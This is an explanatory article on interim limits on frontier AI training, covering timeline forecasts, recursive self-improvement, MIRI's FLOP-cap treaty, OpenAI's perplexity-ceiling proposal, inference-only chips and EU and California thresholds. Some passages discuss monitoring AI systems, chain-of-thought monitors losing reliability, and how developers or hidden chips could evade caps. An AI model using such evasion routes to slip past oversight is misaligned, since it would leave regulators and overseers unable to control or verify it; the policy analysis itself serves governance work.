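# Interim limits on AI training and deployment when the long-run course of AI is deeply uncertain

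## Interim limits and the long-run unknowns

An interim limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a restriction on the training or use of the most capable AI systems that is meant to be revised or lifted on a fixed date or when a stated condition is met. Governments can impose one by law, and developers can adopt one alone or by agreement. Several groups proposed such limits in 2025 and 2026. Proponents want time for safety research to advance or for better evidence about the danger to emerge. Whether the benefits of that time outweigh the drawbacks depends on when very capable systems would otherwise arrive, how fast they would then improve and how much harm they could do, and informed people differ widely on all three.

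### What the limits restrict

Training is the computation that produces a model. A program repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs on a large body of text, code and exercises are close to what the developer wants. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. Most training happens in one large burst, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. This includes internal deployment, when the developer's own staff use a new model, often for weeks or months, before the public sees it.

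The size of either job is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One operation, such as multiplying two numbers, is a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP used to produce it. For example, ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for 100 days at 40% of that speed, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Public debate often confuses two kinds of rule that can use such a count. A cap is a level that nobody may exceed while the limit is in force. A reporting threshold is a level above which an activity stays legal but carries duties, such as notifying an authority or testing the model. Suppose a law sets a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a cap of 10^26. The training run in the example above would be allowed but subject to those duties, while a run four times as large would be prohibited. If lawmakers set the reporting threshold too low,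 some effort is wasted on collecting information nobody needed. If they set the cap too low, society loses whatever benefits the prohibited models would have brought.

An interim limit includes the conditions for ending it. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, lists what a credible pause has to settle in advance: what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A permanent ban needs none of these terms, but it requires the much stronger claim that the activity would be unacceptable in every future worth considering. Under ordinary product regulation, a car maker must meet crash standards for every model it sells, indefinitely, and regulators chose those standards using decades of accident records. An interim limit on AI may apply before there is a product, during training or internal use, and people propose it because such records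 do not exist yet for AI.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

A commuter who has taken the same train for three years knows that it runs late about one morning in ten. She can use those odds to decide how early to leave, weighing the chance of missing a meeting against lost sleep. This is risk with known probabilities, and the standard advice is to choose the option with the best average result.

An eighteen-year-old choosing a trade for a working life of forty years does not know which forces will shape demand for it, and nobody can give him reliable odds. He cannot even be sure what he will want from work when he is fifty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND Corporation study on long-term policy, call this condition deep uncertainty. Under their definition, a decision is deeply uncertain when analysts do not know, or the parties to the decision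 cannot agree on, the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put on the quantities in that model, or the value of the possible outcomes. Because disagreement is enough, a decision can be deeply uncertain even when every party to it feels sure.

AI policy meets all three parts of the definition. Economists still disagree about which model of AI progress is right. Experts give different probabilities, and each is also unsure of their own. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's answers each made up roughly half of the total variation in forecasts. Even if we knew which expert to trust, about half of the variation would remain. Fist and Khan, policy analysts at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warn that slowing AI could delay new cures and abundant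 robotic labour, and people with different values weigh a delayed cure against a lower chance of disaster very differently.

### The date of arrival

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, makes forecasts near the early end of the published range. Its central milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, a shift that took place within a single quarter. The group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again in August 2026. One of its three forecasters gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group's model had produced figures of 70% and nearly 90%, which the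 forecaster lowered as too confident.

A large panel gives much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey set a demanding standard for AGI: a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it comes before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, put the median at 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039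 and 40% by 2050, though this is a rough calculation because medians of separate questions do not strictly combine.

Part of the two-decade gap arises because the forecasts answer different questions. An automated coder could exist for years before any system met the panel's standard. The AI Futures Project also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, while the panel's question does not. This assumption matters to anyone who cites the early dates in favour of a limit, because those dates assume that no limit is in place. Still, these differences cannot explain the whole gap. Murphy and colleagues note that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI laboratories warn of. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of forecasters by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, found that every group had shortened its estimates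 in recent years and that none looked especially reliable.

The case for a limit today is weaker if dangerous systems are further off, because a limit that starts long before they are possible gives up benefits and adds little safety.

### The growth of task horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic cites time horizons of about four minutes for a model from March 2024, an hour and a half for one a year later, and 12 hours for one a year after that. It says the time horizon now doubles roughly every four months, down from seven. Fist and Khan still use seven months. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, the same set of measurements gives a doubling time of 89 days when counted from 2024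 and about 196 days when counted from 2019.

That choice makes a large difference to the forecast for the next two years. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would reach about 160 hours after two years at the slower rate, or four weeks of one person's work. At the faster rate, it would reach about 3,500 hours, which is close to two working years.

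The panel's answers imply slower progress than a doubling time of either seven or four months. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The record was then 1.5 hours, about 2.4 doublings short of eight. Doubling every seven months would reach eight hours in September 2027, and doubling every four months would reach it in February 2027. The median superforecaster gave 2028, and the median expert gave 2030. The experts may foresee a slowdown that has not begun, but their shorter-range answers give reason to doubt this. They expected the record at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and before the survey closed METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

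Faster growth strengthens the case for a limit because it leaves less time between a plainly harmless model and one that may not be harmless.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers also learn to get the same capability from less computation. Algorithmic efficiency measures this. If it improves 3x a year, a given capability needs a third as much training compute each year as the year before. Capability tracks effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain.

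*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the published estimates. Gundlach and colleagues put the efficiency gain in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, at 1.5x a year for small models and 2.5x at the frontier. Ho and colleagues (2024) put it at 3x. For the whole training process, including later stages, Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5x a year and Ho (2026) estimates 10x. Over three years, these rates compound to factors of about 3, 16, 27, 43 and 1,000. The compute a developer needed to match the language model GPT-2 on its training objective fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year, but GPT-2 is an old model and an easy case to measure.

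Much of the spread in these estimates has two causes. First, some estimates cover only pretraining, and gains in later stages may be larger. Second, since 2024 outsiders have had only uncertain estimates of how much compute went into the leading models. Researchers usually infer efficiency gains from the growth in capability that growth in compute doesn't explain, so any error in the compute estimate also causes an error in the efficiency estimate.

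Faster efficiency growth makes the danger more pressing because capability comes sooner. It also makes a cap stated in FLOP less effective, because developers can train a more capable model each year with the same number of FLOP.

### AI doing AI research

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. People disagree about how much AI already contributes to this research and whether each improvement will speed up the next, but nobody claims that the process runs without humans today.

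Most of the detailed evidence comes from inside one company, Anthropic. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company concedes that lines of code are a poor measure of progress. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, which the company thinks is somewhat high.

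In a controlled test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A model from May 2025 made the code three times as fast on average, and one from April 2026 made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. So AI models are already far ahead of skilled people when someone else has set the goal and the scoring.

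To test how well models choose what to pursue, the company picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. For 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This suggests that people at their best still have clearly better judgement than the models.

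Whether all this amounts to a self-sustaining loop is a question about sizes, and Cunningham and colleagues turn it into a formula. Progress in AI capability accelerates by itself, with no growth in human labour or in compute, if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have grown at about 3x a year, so the ratio is 1. The last factor is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A model gains about 6.5 points when its compute rises by a factor of 2.7 (one unit on the natural logarithmic scale), and the calculation assumes that efficiency has the same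 effect. The product then exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The observed figure looks lower. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If AI help made researchers four times as productive over that period, the productivity gain per point is ln(4)/16, or about 9%. Because the fourfold figure is very likely too high, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not currently sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

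Their conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because the formula gives either answer within the range of published inputs. The 15% bar assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year. With Ho's estimate of 10x and nothing else changed, the return to research roughly doubles and the bar drops to about 7%, which the observed 9% exceeds. But if the productivity gain is twofold instead of fourfold, the observed figure falls to about 4%, below even the lower bar. Changing only the efficiency estimate is crude, because research effort may also have grown faster than 3x. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months.

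Several bottlenecks could hold the loop back even if its technical parts strengthen. Research needs both ideas and the computing power to test them. Data may run short. Systems may also become very good at narrow optimisation but stay mediocre at everything else, so that algorithms improve quickly with little effect on the wider economy. At Anthropic, human review is already a bottleneck for the code that Claude writes.

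Speed alone is a poor guide to whether AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a reproduction number, similar to the one in epidemiology, that compares the strength of the self-improvement feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. In this model, a laboratory's number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number stays below 1.

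Forecasts vary as widely as the measurements. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 pilot study by METR that asked whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in May 2026 that a system able to build its own successor was 60% likely to exist by the end of 2028.

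A stronger feedback loop strengthens the case for a limit, especially one that takes effect early and covers the use of models inside the laboratory, where the loop runs.

### Catastrophe and safety research

People setting a limit most need to know the probability that a system of a given capability will cause a catastrophe, but that is where the evidence is thinnest. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a four-month tournament the institute ran in 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic and existential risks and tried to persuade one another. Opinions have stayed far apart since then. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the analysis by Fist and Khan, thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will kill most people on Earth within a decade or two. In the institute's 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters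 expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be good. The two views are compatible, since a person may expect a good outcome and still fear a small chance of a terrible one.

A forecast of catastrophe by some year also combines the chance that a capability arrives with the danger once it has, and anyone setting a limit has to keep these separate. Two people might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 4%. One thinks advanced AI is 80% likely to arrive and 5% likely to go disastrously wrong if it does, while the other thinks it is 10% likely to arrive and 40% likely to go disastrously wrong. When a system near the limit appears, the second person has eight times as much reason to stop it.

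The more likely catastrophe is at a given level of capability, the stronger the case for a limit at that level, provided the limit reduces the danger and doesn't just shift the work to a rival. Chinese developers, for example, trail by about seven months, according to the AI Futures Project's estimate.

The speed of safety research has no agreed unit, but one experiment hints at how automation might affect it. Anthropic gave Claude-based agents the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written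 the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. AI already does best on well-defined problems with a numerical score, and much of safety research is less well defined. If the result does generalise, a limit that keeps good models away from safety researchers will slow the research that the limit was meant to allow time for.

Faster safety research strengthens the case for a short limit and weakens the case for a long one, because each month of delay adds more protection but fewer months are needed.

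### Why the spread has not closed

Years of measurement have not narrowed these ranges, partly because models have reached the limits of what the tests can measure. At those limits, the results fit steady growth and sudden acceleration equally well. On SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, models went from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce published research, they went from about 20% to the top in fifteen months. Anthropic reports that METR could say only that the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, was "at least" 16 hours.

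The laboratories hold the better data and choose what to publish. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for what laboratories spend on running AI models for their own research, which would show most directly how far AI has replaced human researchers. Most of the published evidence is staff opinion. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported productivity gains of 1.4x to 2x, well below the fourfold gain reported in Anthropic's poll. An earlier METR experiment found that AI had slowed experienced programmers down.

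Outsiders cannot check today's coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, yet the estimate chosen can move a forecast by about two years. Kokotajlo's simple method in the August update of the AI Futures Project takes uplift to be 2x now, assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and puts the automated coder at 20x. Going from an excess of 1 to an excess of 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028. Starting instead from 1.04x, his rough lower bound for today's uplift, takes 44 months and gives a date in 2030. The group found it encouraging that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue, gave similar dates, but the same few people picked the inputs to all three, and they allow that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

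Forecasters also have no past case to calibrate against. Economists have measured how research effort turns into progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, and they usually find that ideas get harder to find, so steady growth takes ever more researchers. But none of those fields had a product that did the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore have to assume that AI effort will behave as human effort did. Their way of measuring the return to research also works only while growth stays roughly steady, and a self-sustaining loop would end that steady growth. The AI Futures Project has the same problem with time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would.

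The AI Futures Project said that another year of observations should, on average, narrow the forecast for an automated coder, but that the range could easily widen. If progress turned out slower than expected, the remaining probability would spread over more years.

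## Limits on training: what is counted and where the line is drawn

Anyone drafting a limit on training must choose what to measure and the level at which training must stop, even though no forecast shows where the danger begins. The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ most in what they measure. One counts the operations in a training run, and another scores how well the resulting model predicts text. Others restrict what chips can do or what companies may do with them.

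### A cap on training compute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can proceed safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's draft treaty, which would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, obtain approval in advance and accept monitoring. Smaller runs would need no permission. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had already proposed a treaty banning training above an agreed amount of compute.

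MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the thresholds. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. The openly available models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would have prohibited both. The run of ten thousand chips in the earlier example would exceed the cap by a factor of 35. Models that exist when the treaty begins would stay legal, however large, and their owners could continue post-training (refining a model after pretraining) up to a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP. The draft leaves room for exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

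MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a training run before starting it, and inspectors who monitor the chips can verify the total. However, FLOP track capability only roughly, partly because algorithms and data keep improving and partly because researchers understand much less about the effect of compute used after pretraining. The rules for counting are also unsettled. For example, a regulator would have to decide whether to include the compute an older model uses to write training text for a new one.

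MIRI says that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws, which are equations fitted to past training runs, predict how far a model's error in predicting text will fall as pretraining compute rises. But it is notoriously difficult to work out from that error what the model can do in the world. The equations also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, while both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible once a treaty had stopped that improvement. Until then, it writes, the world would be "taking a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty starts. The lower threshold involves another gamble, that any methods people discover illegally afterwards would not be good enough to train one with 10^22 FLOP.

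MIRI believes that today's models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but it sets the cap far below the frontier, partly because these models may be close to dangerous. AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and there are anecdotal reports that AI is speeding up AI research. MIRI also expects one or two years to pass before any treaty takes effect. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now will be equivalent to a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is about twice what either of those two models used.

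MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. But a driver who brakes too early loses only a few minutes, while a society that stops at 10^24 FLOP loses the benefit of every useful model up to 10^28 if that is where the danger begins. MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would sacrifice much value, and the draft allows the parties to change the thresholds as they learn more. Uncertainty about where the danger begins therefore supports a low initial cap only if the parties can later change it, or if the lost benefits are small compared with the harm the cap prevents.

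### Watching the chips

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty enforced by a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would find existing chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. The treaty would then prohibit concentrations of more than about 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. An H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

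At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips. Occasional visits would not be enough, because the ten thousand chips in the earlier example could perform 10^24 operations in about three days. The coalition would develop tamper-resistant controls inside the chips, which would allow more safe uses with fewer intrusive inspections.

The cap is hardest to enforce on small clusters. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP, a run of unprecedented length that somebody might notice. At the same speed, though, they would pass the lower threshold of 10^22 in about a week. Ten such clusters in different buildings would reach the cap in 73 days if they could cooperate without losing speed. MIRI concedes that clusters of this size probably cannot be monitored reliably. A higher cap would be easier to police, because a run on 100,000 chips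 is much more noticeable than one on 1,000, but MIRI decided not to give this much weight.

Counting FLOP doesn't prevent better algorithms, so the treaty would also restrict research on them. Inspectors would compare each monitored run with a whitelist of methods that existed before the treaty and treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of illegal research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, which makes interviews and whistleblower programmes more practical. That estimate covers only human researchers, and MIRI warns that the research restrictions would become harder to verify if AI systems that could do the work became widespread.

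### A ceiling on how well a model predicts

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring how well a model predicts data instead of how much computation went into it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the abilities of modern AI come mostly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that prompting and later training mainly draw out abilities the model already has. He therefore wants developers to use perplexity, a measure of prediction, to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

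Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on through N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens in a text. Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a very short text probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, which average 0.80, so the perplexity is about 2.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Log-perplexity is the cross-entropy loss, the prediction error in the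 scaling laws.

OpenAI published scores for its own models from GPT-3.5 onwards. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's code, kept out of the models' training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities OpenAI associates with particular scores. Microsoft then tested one of its own models on the same text, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The perplexities below are calculated from the published logarithms.

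| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI or Microsoft reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | A score close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model |
| OpenAI models below 0.8 | under 0.8 | under 2.2 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
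| A later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| Range not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

Pachocki's proposal has no numerical ceiling yet. He expects surprises in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, and asks developers to have shared norms for testing models in that range by the time anyone first uses them. Separately, he proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Chain-of-thought monitors check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and Pachocki expects them to become less reliable. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the full passage in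 *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

OpenAI puts the same idea more generally. It wants limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. The company thinks the test for passing the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the models, which has become harder as models have grown more capable. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify what the threshold is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Several OpenAI staff members told critics that they were not making a specific proposal.

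Pachocki wants to act soon because progress in training may jump. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results. He thinks a similar change could happen in deep learning research "as soon as 2027", with AI finding a series of fundamental improvements to pretraining. He expects AI to help with monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

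### What a perplexity ceiling would catch

A perplexity ceiling's main advantage over a FLOP cap is that it accounts for better algorithms. If a developer finds a way to reach 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, the run may stay under a FLOP cap, but it still reaches a perplexity ceiling of 0.70. A METR employee posting as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, preferred perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

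Limiting perplexity would also partly address MIRI's objection that capability limits come too late. Developers already use scaling laws to forecast a large run's loss from smaller ones, and they can watch the loss fall during training, so they could stop a run when it reached the limit. But they cannot forecast which abilities will come with a given score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's chart. thezvi adds that lower perplexity may not have caused the jump in mathematics at 0.76, because many other things about the models were improving at the same time.

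Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. The most serious for a ceiling is that perplexity misses progress made outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning, for example, makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. If the industry had adopted a ceiling just below GPT-4's score in 2023, GPT-5.2 would have satisfied it.

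Scores are also hard to compare across companies. Developers use different test texts and training data, and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 200 for each. A model that divides the passage into 250 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while one that uses 300 tokens scores 0.67 and appears to have passed through the whole range that worries Pachocki. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive rule would put Anthropic's models closer to any ceiling. Dividing the total by the number of bytes in the passage removes this distortion. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested that companies may have to report this per-byte figure. Microsoft could compare its model directly only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test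 text.

The third weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Part of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity cannot fall to zero, and as models approach the floor, smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. A regulator who wanted evenly spaced thresholds would have to guess where to put them. Finally, perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, so regulators would always need other tests to show what a model can do.

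A ceiling would also give developers a reason to make a model's score look worse than it should, whereas on a leaderboard they gain from making it look better. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects it would be easy to raise a model's perplexity with only a trivial loss of the abilities its developer wants. Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate, but agrees that a developer could quite easily sabotage its score on a known test text. A credible check would therefore need an outside examiner with access to the base model and a test text the developer had never seen.

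Stein-Perlman objects that limiting finished models lets algorithmic progress accumulate, which could end the slowdown abruptly if a rival stole that progress. He prefers caps on compute, followed by waiting periods before deployment. Davidmanheim would first stop all training until there are agreed rules.

Among other developers, Microsoft published its score, but Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capability. thezvi complains that Anthropic has not named a concrete alternative, though he suspects the rules for newly listed companies may prevent it from publishing its perplexity scores before mid-December.

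### Chips that run models but cannot train them

A Berkeley-led working paper from October 2026 proposes building the limit into the hardware with inference-only chips, combined with a pause of about ten years.

Running a model and training one are physically different enough that a chip which does the first but not the second is conceivable. To run a model, a chip passes each token forward through the network, using about two operations per parameter, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training adds a backward pass that calculates how every parameter should change, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter. It also requires chips to keep intermediate results in memory and continually exchange updates, often across thousands of machines. A designer could exploit these differences, for example, by making a chip that blocks changes to an approved model's parameters,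 or one with fast connections to only a small, fixed group of other chips, enough to serve a large model to customers but too few to train one in a reasonable time.

Because the rule prohibits training on these chips, nobody has to guess how many FLOP it would take to train a dangerous model. A more efficient training algorithm also doesn't directly help on a chip that cannot run it. However, the chips already in data centres can still train models, so they would have to be removed, modified or inspected. The treaty described by Scher and colleagues starts with these existing chips. Its inspectors would first have to determine whether a monitored chip was running a model or training one, and mechanisms inside the chip would come later.

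Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference less clear. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards the successful ones. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can use a large share of the computation. A developer with many inference-only chips and a small hidden stock of older chips could produce the attempts on the inference-only chips and update the model on the older ones. A ban on training chips would make such a run slower and more awkward, but would prevent it only if inspectors also found the older chips.

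### Pausing improvement at the frontier

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, includes a negotiated pause, which depends on the consent of the parties it binds. A government could also act on its own territory without waiting for a deal. For the United States, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives four options and recommends starting with the simplest, a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. Harder options could follow if officials were able to carry them out well.

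An inspector would then measure how a company divides its compute and would not need to add up the FLOP in each run. The limit is whatever level of capability the frontier has reached when the pause starts, so the government does not have to estimate what level is dangerous. This makes the rule quick to write, but starting the pause six months later would freeze a more capable set of models.

If a company with 100,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example had to devote 80% of them to inference, the remaining 20,000 could still perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in a month, twenty times MIRI's cap. Requiring 100% would close that gap, but inspectors would still have to separate inference for customers from inference for the company's own research. Otherwise, the company could obey the rule while using its models to design the next generation. Work for customers is easier to confirm because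 customers have their own records of what they bought.

### The lines in European and American law

Existing laws set compute thresholds for reporting but do not cap training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and protect it from theft, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in this category, and the Commission can amend the threshold.

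In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework.

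A training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is legal in both Europe and California. It triggers extra duties under the AI Act but none under SB 53, and it is twenty times MIRI's proposed cap. The legal analysis *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats compute thresholds as triggers for regulation, and adds that courts and regulators might use training compute as a proxy for risk even where no statute sets a threshold. Reporting laws could also make a later cap easier to apply, because they give developers a reason to keep count of their training compute.

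| Design | What it measures | Where the line stands | Effect of the line | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | FLOP in a training run | 10^22 for monitoring, 10^23 for post-training, 10^24 for all training | Approval and monitoring above 10^22, prohibition above the two caps | Coalition inspectors and national intelligence agencies |
| Pachocki's common limits | Log-perplexity and other measurements | No figure set | Developers stop until they reach a monitoring milestone | Nobody named, but an outside examiner would need the base model |
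| Inference-only chips | Whether a chip can train a model | No training on the restricted chips | Chips run finished models only, during a pause of about ten years | Chip makers and inspectors |
| AI Futures Project's first option for the US | How a company divides its compute | The frontier when the pause begins | No improvement of frontier models, including internal ones | US government, with customers' records as a cross-check |
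| EU AI Act | Cumulative training FLOP | 10^25 | Notification, testing, risk reduction and incident reports | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Training FLOP, including later modifications | 10^26 | Publication duties and incident reports | State authorities |

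## How a fixed training cap loses force

How long a FLOP cap remains effective depends mainly on how fast algorithms and data improve. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from less than 2x to 60x.

### The erosion formula

Let C be the cap, F the size of a larger run that somebody could carry out today, and a the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. After one year, a developer can match today's larger run with F/a FLOP, and after T years with F/a^T. The cap no longer keeps that capability out of reach once F/a^T has fallen to C, which happens after

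T = ln(F/C) / ln(a) years.

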